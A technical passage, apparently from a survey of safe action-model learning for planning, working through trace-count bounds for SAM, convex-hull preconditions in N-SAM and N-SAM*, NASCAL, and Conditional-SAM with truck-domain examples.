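The total is S = 8. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 20 × (17.58 + 3.00), or 412 traces after rounding up. Juba and colleagues give 324 for the same domain because they count only two fluents and leave out the last row, which makes S = 6. Their own list of preconditions and effects includes the package's location, so 412 is the better figure.

Reducing δ, the risk of an unrepresentative training set, takes few extra traces. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement from 412 traces to 490. With δ kept at 0.05, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the requirement from 412 to 2,058, because the number of traces is inversely proportional to ε.

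### Why the bound holds

The proof uses a property that Juba and colleagues call adequacy. A model is ε-adequate if at most a fraction ε of new traces contain a step that the model forbids. An action that appears in none of the training traces counts as forbidden in every state.

With a safe, ε-adequate model, a complete planner solves at least a fraction 1 − ε of new problems. For all but a fraction ε of them, the model permits every step of the accompanying trace and, because it is safe, predicts the right state after each step. The trace is therefore a valid plan under the learned model, so the planner will find that plan or another one.

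What remains is to show that the learner is unlikely to return an inadequate model:

1. Take one particular inadequate model. Each training trace has more than an ε chance of containing a step that this model forbids. Such a trace rules the model out, because the learner deletes any precondition that the step violates. The learner can return this model only if all m traces lack such a step, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, and this is no more than e^(−εm).
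2. Count the possible models. For each of the S ways to fill a fluent's slots, an action's preconditions can include the fluent, its negation or neither. The same goes for its effects. That makes 3^(2S) models.
3. Add up the probabilities. The chance that the learner returns any inadequate model is at most the number of models times the chance for each, or 3^(2S) · e^(−εm). Setting this to at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

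The truck domain has 3^16 possible models, about 43 million. After 412 traces, the chance that the learner could still return any particular inadequate model is about one in 900 million. Multiplying the number of models by this chance gives just under 0.05.

The number of models grows exponentially with S, but each extra trace cuts the probability from the first step by the same factor, so the required number of traces grows only linearly with S.

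### The bound for ground actions

Stern and Juba's earlier bound covers the learner that treats each ground action separately:

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

In this formula |A| is the number of ground actions, |X| is the number of state variables, and d is the largest number of values that any variable can take. In the two-variable form of the truck domain, |A| = 12, |X| = 2, and d = 4 because the package's location has four possible values. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7,258 traces.

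The proof has the same structure but deals separately with actions missing from the traces. Stern and Juba in effect treat an action as common if it appears in at least a fraction ε/(2|A|) of traces, which here is one in 480. With enough traces, the learner will probably see every common action. The rare actions together appear in at most a fraction ε/2 of traces, so missing them accounts for at most half the allowed failure rate. The other half covers common actions whose learned preconditions are still too strict.

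Much of the 7,258 comes from merging these two requirements into one formula. Considered separately, the first requires 2,964 traces to see all the common actions, and the second requires 1,586 to loosen their preconditions. The same traces serve both purposes, so 2,964 are enough in total.

The published proof also has a small gap. It counts d^|X| possible sets of preconditions for each action, which omits the option that an action has no condition on some variable. The figure of 1,586 includes that option, so the formula is loose enough to cover the gap here, but it might not be in a domain with many two-valued variables. Replacing ln d with ln(d + 1) repairs the proof and raises the result by less than 60%.

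A larger weakness is that the bound for ground actions grows with the number of objects. With 100 locations, one truck and one package, there are 10,100 ground actions, and the formula gives about 38 million traces. The bound for lifted actions stays at 412 traces because the number of objects doesn't appear in it.

Both results assume that preconditions are plain lists of literals. For some preconditions on numbers, such as that one quantity must not exceed another, no finite number of traces is enough.

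### Why far fewer traces usually suffice

SAM recovered the true model from at most two traces in each of the twelve competition domains, while the formula gives 412 traces for the small truck domain. The formula is correct, but its number is higher because it has to cover every possible true model and every possible source of problems. The truck domain shows how much each of these requirements raises the number.

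Part of the 412 traces required comes from counting effects. Adequacy depends only on which steps a model permits, so two models with the same preconditions are either both adequate or both inadequate. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) leaves ordinary effects out of the count when it extends the proof. In the truck domain, move then has 9 possible sets of preconditions, and load and unload have 27 each. Adding one possibility per action, in case the learner never sees that action, gives 10 × 28 × 28 = 7,840 possibilities instead of 43 million and lowers the requirement to 240 traces.

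The number of traces required falls again for someone who knows the true model. One transition of each lifted action is enough to learn this domain, so the learned model can fail only on problems that need an action absent from the traces. With three actions, there are seven possible sets of missing actions. Running the same argument over seven cases instead of 7,840 gives 99 traces. This calculation can't be done in advance, because the true model is what the learner is trying to find.

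Even 99 traces are enough for the least favourable mix of problems, such as one where only 5% of problems involve a package. If every problem is a delivery from one location to another with the truck starting somewhere else, every trace contains all three actions, so a single trace is enough.

Some sources of problems require many traces. Suppose a ground learner uses traces from a company where 90% of deliveries follow one route. The other 10% are spread evenly over 100 rare routes, each of which needs its own drive action. The failure rate falls to 5% only when the traces cover half of the rare routes. Since each rare route appears about once in a thousand traces, that takes about 700 traces, most of which repeat the common route and add no new information.

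Mordoch and colleagues use a distribution of this kind to prove that no safe learner can avoid the exponential growth that conditional effects cause. In their construction, all but a fraction 4ε of the problems have an empty goal, so nearly every trace is uninformative.

The formula is also of little use with small data sets. For the truck domain with δ = 0.05, it guarantees a failure rate of at most 21% after 100 traces. With 20 traces or fewer, the limit is above 100% and so guarantees nothing, even though one trace may have been enough.

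### Checking a learned model on fresh traces

Once some traces exist, a direct test is usually better than the formula. The engineer sets aside a random sample of traces before learning and then checks, without needing a planner, whether the learned model permits every step in them.

If the model permits all 59 traces in a sample, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. A model that rejected 5% or more of new traces would permit all 59 with a probability of at most 0.95^59, which is just under 5%. The true failure rate may be lower, because a planner can sometimes find another plan when the model rejects the recorded one.

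This works whatever the value of S. A few traces for learning and 59 for testing can replace the 412 in the truck domain or the thousands a larger domain would need. The formula is still useful for deciding how many traces to collect before any data come in, and it guarantees success in advance, whereas a learned model may fail the test.

The engineer has to choose the sample size before the test, because anyone who keeps drawing new samples until the model passes will eventually get a pass by luck. After the test, the learner can also use the 59 test traces. More traces only make a safe model more permissive, so its failure rate can't rise.

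### When some problems have no solution

The bounds count only failures on solvable problems. In practice, a planner may also face unsolvable problems, so a "no plan" answer can mean either that the problem is unsolvable or that the learned model is too strict.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 problems are solvable and the model fails on 5% of those. The planner then reports "no plan" for the 200 unsolvable problems and for 40 solvable ones. One in six of its "no plan" answers is wrong, although the model meets its 5% target.

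Stern and Juba show how to choose ε to control this error. Let μ be the share of problems that are solvable, and let γ be the highest acceptable probability that a "no plan" answer is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the requirement is

εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ) ≤ γ

The numerator is the probability of a solvable problem that the model fails on, and the denominator is the probability of any "no plan" answer. Solving for ε gives

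ε ≤ γ(1 − μ) / (μ(1 − γ))

Stern and Juba print 1 + γ instead of 1 − γ in the denominator of the limit on ε. This algebraic slip makes the limit stricter, so anyone who follows it still gets the guarantee. With μ = 0.8 and γ = 0.05, the correct limit is about 0.0132 and the printed one is about 0.0119.

In the truck domain, the correct limit raises the requirement from 412 traces to 1,564. Each trace must come from a solved problem, so if only 80% of problems are solvable, it takes about 1,955 problems to produce that many.

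The requirement gets harder to meet as the share of solvable problems rises. At μ = 0.99, ε has to be about 0.0005, which takes about 38,700 traces. If every problem is solvable, every "no plan" answer is wrong, regardless of the amount of data. When most problems are solvable, a "no plan" answer from a learned model is therefore weak evidence that no plan exists.

### What voids the completeness promise

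The guarantee applies to new problems drawn from the same distribution as the traces. If the distribution changes, a safe model is still safe, but it may fail to solve the new problems, and the formula no longer bounds how often it fails.

One of Mordoch and colleagues' tests uses a Minecraft domain in which the agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. In the recorded traces, the agent never has a pogo stick before an action, so the learned model includes "no pogo stick" as a precondition of every action. This precondition is harmless when the task is to craft a first pogo stick, but an agent that starts with one can't take any action. More traces from the same source would not remove the precondition, because none of them would show the agent acting while it has a pogo stick.

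The model learned for Rovers, a competition domain in which vehicles collect samples and transmit the results, had a similar precondition. After 80 training traces, it let a rover transmit rock data only if the rover also had equipment for analysing soil. A more specialised rover added to the fleet without soil equipment might be unable to report its findings.

Moving to larger problems can also count as a change of source. The lifted bound does not depend on the number of objects, but D includes how many objects the problems have. Suppose all the traces come from short routes on which no truck needs refuelling. The learner then never sees the refuelling action, and the model fails on long routes, no matter how many short ones the traces cover.

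The independence of the traces matters too. If an operator records 412 deliveries from one depot on one day, those traces may contain little more information than a handful from varied deliveries.

#### Weak and narrow sources of traces

Traces come only from solved problems. Juba and colleagues assume that a complete planner produced them. Logs from a human operator, or from a real planner with limited time and memory, lack the hard problems that went unsolved.

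Stern and Juba deal with this by redefining μ as the share of problems that the source of the traces can solve, which makes the guarantee relative to that share. If 80% of problems are solvable but the source solves only half of these, then with ε = 0.05 the learned model is guaranteed to solve at least 38% of all problems. The calculation for "no plan" answers changes in the same way. It now limits how often the source could have solved a problem that the learned model can't, but does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

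Traces that show only a few ways of solving problems are less of a concern, as long as those ways work. Stern and Juba allow any relation between problems and traces, even one chosen by an adversary. If the operators always take the same detour, the learned model may permit only that detour, but it can still solve new problems that way. The guarantee concerns whether a plan exists, so the plan may be long or inefficient. If the detour closes, planning may fail because the model may forbid the direct road, which the operators never used.

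#### Planner time-outs

The theorems also assume that the planner has unlimited time. With a deadline, the planner may fail to find a plan that exists under the learned model, and extra preconditions can make the search harder by ruling out the plans that are easiest to find.

In their tests, Mordoch and colleagues gave each of two planners up to 30 minutes per problem. They built their data set only from problems that planners had already solved with the true model, so their success rates leave out problems that were too hard for the planners from the start. Anyone who measures the failure rate of a learned model should record time-outs separately from proofs that no plan exists. More traces will make many of the problems without a plan solvable, but a time-out may call for a better planner.

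#### Rare but vital actions

Under ε, each problem counts in proportion to its frequency, regardless of what is at stake. Suppose an emergency shutdown appears in one trace out of 10,000. There is a 96% chance that 412 traces don't include it, in which case the model has no shutdown action. The guarantee still holds, since one problem in 10,000 is well within the permitted 5%. It would take about 30,000 random traces to have a 95% chance of seeing the shutdown at least once.

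An operator can fix this by deliberately demonstrating the action. With a lifted learner, one or a few demonstrations may be enough, though they should cover the different states in which the agent might need to shut down. The bound still holds when these demonstrations are added to a random sample, because extra traces can only expand what the model permits.

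## Learning conditions and effects on numbers

The truck in the earlier examples could drive anywhere at any time, but a real truck burns fuel and can only make a trip if it has enough left. Numeric planning covers such cases by using numeric variables alongside the true-or-false fluents. Preconditions can then compare numbers, and effects can calculate new values from old ones.

Suppose one unit of fuel takes the truck one unit of distance. The action move then has an extra precondition, fuel ≥ distance, and an extra effect, fuel := fuel − distance. In *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models*, Mordoch, Juba and Stern (2023) extended SAM to Numeric SAM (N-SAM), which learns such preconditions and effects.

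### Why the learner needs assumptions

If the learner assumes nothing about the form of numeric preconditions, a safe model can permit an action only at the exact values in the traces. For example, traces of a truck making a trip with 5 units of fuel and again with 8 don't prove that it can make the trip with 6, because the precondition might exclude that value. With continuous variables, a new problem almost never repeats the values in the traces.

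Mordoch and colleagues prove a more precise result by linking safe learning to a classification task in which the learner sees only examples that meet an unknown condition. They turn each example into a one-step trace that starts in a state described by the example, with a flag switched off. The domain's only action switches the flag on. The goal is to have the flag on, so every plan needs this action, and its learned precondition can serve as the classifier. If the model is safe, the classifier never accepts a case that fails the condition, and if the model is also approximately complete, the classifier accepts nearly all cases that meet it. So if a type of condition can't be learned with these guarantees from such examples, no safe learner can learn it as a precondition.

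Classifiers cannot learn some very simple preconditions from positive examples alone. Goldberg showed this in 1992 for single linear inequalities in two variables, such as fuel ≥ distance, and Kivinen showed it in 1995 for either-or conditions on single numbers, such as "below 3 or above 7". Classifiers can learn boxes, which set separate limits on each variable.

"Impossible" here means that no number of traces guarantees a model that is both safe and approximately complete. N-SAM gives up the guarantee of approximate completeness. It keeps SAM's assumptions, including full and noise-free observation, and adds two that let it prove some unseen states safe:

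- Numeric preconditions are linear inequalities.
- Each numeric effect sets a variable to a weighted sum of the old values plus a constant.

Mordoch and colleagues found that nine of twelve benchmark domains met N-SAM's requirements, some only with an extension for polynomials. The other three had conditional effects or preconditions that require exact equality, which their program did not support.

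### How N-SAM works

For each lifted action, N-SAM does the following:

1. Learn the Boolean preconditions and effects with SAM.
2. Treat the numeric values in each pre-state as a point, and compute the convex hull of all the points. With two variables, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The sides of the hull are linear inequalities, which become the numeric preconditions.
3. For each numeric variable, use linear regression to find the weights that turn the pre-state values into the post-state value.

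Suppose the traces contain three drives:

| Fuel before | Distance | Fuel after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |

The hull of the three pre-states is a triangle, and its sides give these preconditions:

- 3 × distance − fuel ≥ 1
- 3 × fuel − distance ≥ 13
- fuel + distance ≤ 11

For the effect, each drive gives one equation of the form

fuel after = w₀ + w₁ × fuel + w₂ × distance

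The only solution to the three equations is w₀ = 0, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, which is the true effect.

The learned preconditions are much less accurate. They allow a trip of 3 with 6 units of fuel, since the point (6, 3) lies inside the triangle, but not a trip of 1 with 7 units, because (7, 1) violates the first inequality. They also exclude a trip of 3 with 20 units, because the traces never show the truck driving with that much fuel and so don't rule out the possibility that a heavy tank stops it from moving.

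### Why the hull is safe

Every point in the hull is a weighted average of recorded points, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. For example:

(6, 3) = ½ (5, 2) + ¼ (8, 3) + ¼ (6, 5)

Spare fuel, fuel − distance, averages in the same way. It was 3, 5 and 1 in the recorded drives, so at (6, 3) it is ½ × 3 + ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 3. An average of non-negative numbers is non-negative, so the true precondition must hold at (6, 3).

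The same reasoning works for any linear inequality. Write the true precondition as w·s + b ≥ 0, and let s = Σ λᵢsᵢ be an average of recorded pre-states sᵢ. Then

w·s + b = Σ λᵢ (w·sᵢ + b) ≥ 0

The learner doesn't need to know w or b. If the action has several numeric preconditions, the argument applies to each one.

Predictions are correct for a similar reason. The learned and true effects are both linear and agree on every recorded pre-state, so they agree on every average of those states.

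The proof in the 2023 conference paper mixes only two recorded states at a time, so it doesn't cover (6, 3), which requires mixing all three. An expanded version of a follow-up paper fixes this by allowing any number of states.

### Learning from too few observations

With n numeric variables, the regression has n + 1 unknown weights, so N-SAM needs n + 1 transitions whose pre-states are affinely independent. For two variables, this means three points that are not on one line. Until the traces contain these transitions, N-SAM leaves the action out of the model.

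*Enhancing Numeric-SAM for Learning with Few Observations* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction with a version called N-SAM*. It finds the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains the recorded pre-states, computes the hull inside that space, and then adds equality preconditions that restrict the action to states in it.

Suppose the learner has seen only the first two drives, (5, 2) and (8, 3). N-SAM* permits driving on the segment between them, where 3 × distance − fuel = 1 and fuel is between 5 and 8. The two drives give only two equations for three weights, so many effect formulas fit. One is the true formula, fuel − distance, and another is (2 × fuel − 1) / 3. Both predict 4 at (6.5, 2.5), halfway along the segment. They disagree at (6, 5), predicting 1 and about 3.7 respectively, but the equality precondition forbids driving there. N-SAM*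 can therefore use any formula that fits the data.

After a single observed drive, the numeric preconditions permit only the exact values in that drive. In a lifted model, those values may belong to another truck on another road of the same length, so the preconditions don't limit the action to the original truck and road.

The published pseudocode for N-SAM contains an error. It requires the table of pre-states to have rank n + 1, but the table has only n columns, so its rank is at most n and every action would fail the check. Adding a column of ones fixes this.

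#### In what sense N-SAM* is optimal

Mordoch and colleagues also prove that no safe model learned from the same traces permits an action where N-SAM*'s model forbids it. The argument is the same as for SAM, with the sides of the hull in place of literals. The equalities need one extra step, which shows that if a state violates an equality, the true precondition might be an inequality that holds everywhere on the flat space but fails in that state.

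Here too, "safe" must mean provably safe given the traces. The proof also assumes that any linear inequality might be a precondition, so a learner that knows more about the domain can permit actions in more states.

The versions of this work make different claims. The conference paper covers only N-SAM, which is not optimal because it discards actions that N-SAM* can safely keep. The optimality theorem for N-SAM*, in the expanded version, compares models learned from the same set of traces. It does not bound the number of traces needed, although the abstract of the first N-SAM* paper could suggest such a bound by calling the algorithm optimal "in terms of sample complexity".

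### Why no number of traces is enough

A learner can fail no matter how many traces it has. For example, suppose every problem requires one drive, and the pre-states are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2 centred on fuel 10 and distance 5. The true precondition, fuel ≥ distance, holds everywhere on this circle.

A straight line can separate any unrecorded point on the circle from all the recorded ones, so a linear precondition could allow every recorded drive and forbid the drive at that point. A safe learner must therefore forbid it too. A new problem almost never repeats a recorded point, so the model fails on practically every new problem, even after a million traces.

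This can't happen with Boolean preconditions. Whenever SAM's current model rules out a recorded step, SAM deletes at least one literal. An action with n parameter-bound fluents starts with 2n literals and loses half of them at the first transition, so the model can wrongly rule out a step at most n + 1 times per action. On the circle, by contrast, every new drive adds a corner to the hull, and the number of corners has no limit.

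Most real data are less awkward than the circle, and the hull gives a rough estimate of the failure rate. Suppose each trace contains one independent use of the action. Any of the recorded pre-states was equally likely to come last, and the last one lay outside the hull of the earlier ones exactly when it is a corner of the final hull. The share of recorded points that are corners therefore estimates how often the model will disallow the action in the next pre-state. If 30 of 1,000 points are corners, the estimate is 3%, while on the circle it is 100%.

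### Supplying the slopes in advance

A learner that has to allow for lines of every slope fails on the circle. *Learning Numeric Action Models with Anytime Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2026) avoids this problem by supplying the slopes. Its system, NASCAL, takes the variable part of each possible inequality, such as "fuel − distance", as input and learns only the threshold.

In the three recorded drives, fuel − distance was 3, 5 and 1, so NASCAL learns the precondition fuel − distance ≥ 1. The model now permits a trip of distance 1 with 7 units of fuel and a trip of distance 3 with 20 units. It excludes only trips that would leave less than one unit in the tank.

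A useful trace bound exists again in this case, although Aineto and Scala don't give one. With a single known slope and known effects, the model fails only on problems that need a lower value of fuel − distance than any trace contains. Even on the circle, 59 traces give 95% confidence that such problems make up less than 5% of the total, by the same calculation as for a test sample.

The guarantee now depends on the list of slopes. If driving also has a load weight limit and the list contains only "fuel − distance", the model will permit driving with too heavy a load. A user who is unsure can list extra slopes, which keeps the model safe but makes it stricter. For example, adding a minimum for distance would make the model reject (7, 1) again, because no recorded trip was shorter than 2. As the list grows to include every possible slope, the permitted region shrinks to the convex hull.

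NASCAL also learns a second, optimistic model from failed attempts. If the truck fails to make a trip of 6 with 4 units of fuel, the true threshold must be above −2. The recorded successes show that it is at most 1. The conservative model uses 1 as its threshold and the optimistic model uses −2, so the true precondition lies between them.

NASCAL's conservative model can omit transitions on which all consistent models agree, contrary to a theorem by Aineto and Scala. The model leaves an action out until the data determine its effects uniquely. In their own example, a variable goes from 1 to 3 in the only demonstration. Infinitely many effect formulas fit, but all of them take 1 to 3, so every consistent model contains this transition and the conservative model does not. The conservative model is still safe, and it could permit more transitions with N-SAM*'s equality preconditions. The problem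 does not arise if every effect adds or subtracts a constant, because one demonstration then determines the effects.

Aineto and Scala compared NASCAL with N-SAM on six domains. They measured the share of valid transitions that each conservative model permits and the length of the shortest plans found with it. NASCAL reached a high share with less data, especially in Sailing and Shapes, which have complicated numeric regions. The methods performed similarly in Counters and Block-grouping. N-SAM solved no test problems in Rover and Shapes because its preconditions were too strict. The researchers say the comparison shows the value of knowing the slopes, which N-SAM is not given. They did not test N-SAM*.

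### Polynomial preconditions

N-SAM can also handle polynomials if a person supplies the highest degree. It adds a new variable for each product of the original variables up to that degree, then applies the linear method to the longer list. For example, if x = 3, y = 5 and the degree is 2, the list becomes x, y, xy, x² and y², with values 3, 5, 15, 9 and 25.

This works well for effects, but squares cause serious trouble for preconditions. Suppose fuel is the only variable and was 4, 5 and 8 in the recorded pre-states. Adding its square gives the points (4, 16), (5, 25) and (8, 64), which lie on a parabola. A fuel value of 6 gives (6, 36), which is outside their convex hull. Like the circle, a parabola is curved everywhere, so no new point on it falls inside the hull of earlier ones.

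The refusal is correct given the assumptions, because the quadratic precondition (fuel − 6)² ≥ 1 allows all three recorded values but forbids 6. A similar precondition can forbid any single unseen state, however many variables there are. So if the list includes the square of every variable, a safe model can permit only numeric states that appear exactly in the traces.

The extension is useful for preconditions only if someone narrows the list of terms. Mordoch and colleagues did this in their tests on two polynomial domains by telling the learner which terms each action uses. In Zenotravel, a domain about air travel, this cut the longest list from 54 terms to 5. They narrowed the lists because their hull software, Qhull, handles at most eight dimensions, but the parabola shows that faster software would not have been enough. When the list is supplied this way, the model's safety depends on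 the list being complete.

### When numeric limits depend on Boolean facts

N-SAM learns Boolean and numeric preconditions separately, which is unsafe if one depends on the other. Suppose the truck needs 5 units of spare fuel to set off with the package but none when empty, and the traces include both kinds of drive. SAM then drops both literals about the package. The hull covers all the drives together, so the model may permit a loaded truck to leave with almost no spare fuel.

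In the 2025 workshop paper *Learning Sound and Complete Preconditions in Complex Real-World Domains*, Heesch, Ludwig and colleagues proposed a separate hull for each combination of Boolean values in the traces. The truck would have one hull for loaded drives and another for empty ones. They proved that if the valid numeric region for each combination is convex, the learned preconditions never permit an invalid action. This assumption is weaker than N-SAM's, but the result covers only preconditions, and a planner also needs correct effects.

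The preconditions are complete only if the traces include every valid combination of Boolean values and the corners of each region. Random samples of continuous values almost never hit a corner exactly, so in practice the hulls only approach the true regions. The method also can't transfer evidence from one combination to another, so with 13 Boolean variables, each of the 8,192 possible combinations needs its own data.

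Heesch and colleagues tested the method on a model of a factory cell where a robot places inserts on car windows. They drew 1,000 valid pre-states from a model written by experts and measured how long learning and planning took, but not how much of the true region the learned preconditions covered. They also compared the method with one that uses a single hull for all combinations. They state in their results section that all plans were valid, but in their discussion that this comparison method produced invalid ones.

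### The cost of hulls

The conference paper describes N-SAM's running time as polynomial, including in the number of variables. The expanded version of the follow-up corrects this. For T transitions and n numeric variables, with n at least 4, its bound on the time for one hull grows as

T^⌊n/2⌋ / ⌊n/2⌋!

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. With 1,000 transitions, this is 500,000 for four variables and about 42 billion for eight.

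Planning can become slow well before learning does. Heesch and colleagues report these average times in seconds for their factory domain:

| Numeric variables | Learning, separate hulls | Planning, separate hulls | Planning, one hull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 2.33 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 48.19 | 535.38 |

Part of the increase comes from the domain, because the researchers added preconditions along with the variables. But when they used a plain list of the recorded states as the precondition, planning took only 1.74 seconds with six variables.

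Much of the computation goes into writing out the sides of the hull. Checking whether one state lies inside a hull doesn't require them, because a linear program can search directly for suitable weights in polynomial time, but standard planners need explicit inequalities. A simpler way to reduce the computation is to use a smaller region with fewer sides, such as the hull of a well-chosen subset of the points, since any region inside the full hull is also safe.

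### Rounding and the guarantee

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually round, which can permit an action in states outside the hull. In one of Mordoch and colleagues' examples, an action has three recorded pre-states. The cost is 0 in only one of them, where the first variable is 11, so the exact hull permits no other value of that variable when the cost is 0. The published inequalities have two decimals, with 0.99 in place of roughly 0.995, and they also permit 10.9. Tightening each inequality by more than its rounding error would prevent this, but the model would then exclude some recorded states.

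Rounding also affects predictions. The conference paper therefore defines a model as ε-safe if every action it permits is applicable and the predicted state is within ε of the real one. (This ε is a distance, not the failure rate in the trace bounds.) Mordoch and colleagues state that the total error is then at most ε times the length of the plan. This bound holds if no action magnifies existing errors. If each action doubles a quantity, ten steps can produce an error of 1,023ε instead of 10ε.

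Even a small error can make a plan fail if the truck needs all its fuel. The expanded version of the follow-up therefore requires every pre-state recorded in the traces to lie inside the true precondition's region, at least ε times the maximum plan length from its boundary. The drive at (6, 5) is 0.5 from the boundary, measured by the largest change in either variable, because the closest boundary point is (5.5, 5.5). With an error of 0.01 per step, this distance is enough for plans of up to 50 steps.

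This condition is hard to check without knowing the true precondition, and it excludes the traces that would extend the hull furthest, such as a drive that empties the tank. It also doesn't guarantee that a plan meets numeric goals. A plan that should leave exactly 3 units of fuel may leave 2.99, so the goal needs a tolerance too.

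## Learning conditional effects and either-or preconditions

The actions so far have had a plain list of preconditions and the same effects every time. PDDL also allows three features that break this pattern:

- A conditional effect changes a fact only if a further condition holds. For example, driving charges a truck's battery if its solar panel is open.
- A universal effect applies to every object that meets a condition, even if the object is not a parameter of the action. For example, when a lift stops at a floor, every passenger going to that floor gets off.
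- A disjunctive precondition offers alternatives. For example, a truck can drive if it has petrol or a charged battery.

Conditional effects, universal effects and disjunctive preconditions each reduce what a learner can conclude from a single transition. If effects are unconditional, a battery that is still flat after a drive shows that driving does not charge it, but with conditional effects, the condition may have been false. When the battery does charge, any fact that was true beforehand might be the condition. Universal effects create the same doubt about every object in the domain, so when a lift stops at a floor that is no passenger's destination, the learner finds out nothing about who gets off. With disjunctive preconditions, a drive with an empty tank doesn't show that petrol is irrelevant, because the car may need either petrol or a charged battery.

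### Conditional-SAM

Conditional-SAM, from Mordoch and colleagues' 2024 paper on conditional effects, is a safe learner for the first two features. Like SAM, it needs full and noise-free traces. It also assumes that the condition of an effect contains at most n literals, where the user supplies n, and that an action has at most one condition for making any given literal true. Under the second assumption, driving can't have two separate conditions that each cause the battery to become charged.

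For each action, the learner starts with every literal as a precondition. For each literal that the action might make true, it also lists every candidate condition: "always", and every combination of up to n literals. It then processes each transition as follows:

1. Delete from the preconditions every literal that is false in the pre-state, as SAM does.
2. For each literal that is false in the post-state, discard every candidate condition that held in the pre-state. If one of those were the true condition, the literal would have become true.
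3. For each literal that became true, record it as a known effect and discard every candidate that was false in the pre-state.

Several candidates may survive, so the learner adds preconditions that block the action wherever the survivors disagree. For a known effect l with surviving candidates c₁, …, cᵣ, the added precondition is

l ∨ (c₁ ∧ … ∧ cᵣ) ∨ (¬c₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬cᵣ)

In words, the precondition requires that l is already true, that all the candidates hold, or that none of them does. The learned effect makes l true when all the candidates hold. If l never became true in the traces, the learner adds no effect and leaves the "all the candidates hold" option out of the precondition.

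### A transition worked by hand

Suppose the truck has three fluents: sunny, panel open and battery charged. Their negations are cloudy, panel closed and battery flat. With n = 1, each literal has seven candidate conditions: "always" and the six literals. The true condition for charging is "panel open".

In the first recorded drive, the weather is sunny, the panel is open and the battery goes from flat to charged. The learner deletes the preconditions "cloudy", "panel closed" and "battery charged", which were false before the drive. It records "battery charged" as a known effect and discards the same three literals as candidate conditions for that effect, leaving "always", "sunny", "panel open" and "battery flat". "Cloudy", "panel closed" and "battery flat" are false after the drive, so for each of them the learner discards the four candidate conditions that held before the drive.

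In the second drive, the weather is cloudy, the panel is closed and the battery stays flat. This rules out "always" and "battery flat" as conditions for charging. Two candidates are left, and the model treats a drive with a flat battery as follows:

| Weather and panel | Candidates that hold | Learned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunny, open | Both | Permits the drive and predicts a charged battery |
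| Cloudy, closed | Neither | Permits the drive and predicts a flat battery |
| Sunny, closed | "Sunny" | Forbids the drive |
| Cloudy, open | "Panel open" | Forbids the drive |

A third drive, in sunshine with the panel closed, leaves the battery flat and so eliminates "sunny". The learner has now identified the condition for charging, but the model still forbids driving under clouds with the panel open, because the traces don't rule out that this might make the sun come out. The learner must rule out such effects for every literal, including those that never change, which is one reason it needs so much data. A fourth drive, under clouds with the panel open and the battery already charged, removes this last restriction.

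### The guarantee and its cost

Mordoch and colleagues prove that the learned model is safe. The learner never discards the true condition, so if all the surviving candidates hold, the true one does too, and if none holds, the true one is false. If the literal is already true, the effect would change nothing. The published proof covers only missing effects that the learner has never observed, but the same reasoning applies to known effects.

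For |T| transitions and |F| fluents, the running time is of order

|T| · |F|^(n+1) · (e/n)^n

where e is about 2.718. It is polynomial for a fixed n but grows exponentially with n. So does the number of traces that is enough for approximate completeness:

m ≥ (ln(1/δ) + |F||A| · (ln 3 + 2C ln 2)) / ε

Here |A| is the number of actions, and C = (2e|F|/n)^n is an estimate of the number of candidate conditions for each literal.

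For one action, ten fluents and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives about 15,000 traces for n = 1, 205,000 for n = 2 and 1.65 million for n = 3. Part of the increase comes from C, which is a loose estimate of the number of candidates. The exact numbers are 21, 201 and 1,161, and using them reduces the requirement to roughly 6,000, 56,000 and 320,000 traces.

Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can avoid this growth. Their proof uses a domain in which any combination of n "flag" fluents might trigger an unwanted side effect, and a learner can rule out a combination only by seeing the action work when that combination holds. They call their bound asymptotically optimal, which is true for a fixed n, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows by a factor of about 16 each time n increases by one.

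Learning universal effects also requires the user to say how many extra variables an effect can have. The lift example has one, which stands for any passenger. One stop then provides evidence about every passenger, but the blocking preconditions must also hold for every passenger.

### Correct models that planners could not use

Mordoch and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM on six benchmark domains. They generated 100 solved problems per domain (52 for Nurikabe), used five-fold cross-validation, and gave two planners 60 seconds per test problem. The results with the most training traces were:

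| Domain | Longest condition | Problems solved | Other outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite | 1 | 100% | None |
| Maintenance | 1 | 100% | None |
| Miconic (lifts) | 2 | 100% | None |
| CityCar | 1 | 25% | 75% timed out |
| Briefcase | 1 | 16% | 25% timed out; 59% exhausted the computer's resources |
| Nurikabe | 3 | 0% | Not broken down |

(The paper's text gives 19% for Briefcase.) Satellite is a weak test. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, point out that its conditions are redundant, so ordinary effects would describe it equally well.

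In the states that appear in the traces, the learned models for CityCar and Briefcase permitted at least 99% of the actions that the true models permit, so the failures in these domains don't come from a lack of data. Mordoch and colleagues suggest that the added universal preconditions overwhelmed the planners. In CityCar, the share of solved problems fell as traces were added, because a single trace doesn't include the action for destroying a road, and the model became much harder to plan with once the traces included it.

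Jewett and colleagues' tests support this explanation. In Nurikabe, Conditional-SAM's models correctly classified every test action as possible or impossible and predicted all the changes, yet the planner solved no problems with them. Their CityCar result is harder to explain, because only 99.9% of the actions that the learned models permitted were possible, and a safe model must score exactly 100%. The cause could be a bug, or a feature of the domain that violates an assumption.

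An engineer can simplify an unwieldy model by making it stricter. For example, replacing a three-way precondition with "none of the candidates holds" keeps the model safe and gives the planner less to reason about, but the planner can no longer solve some solvable problems.

### Either-or preconditions

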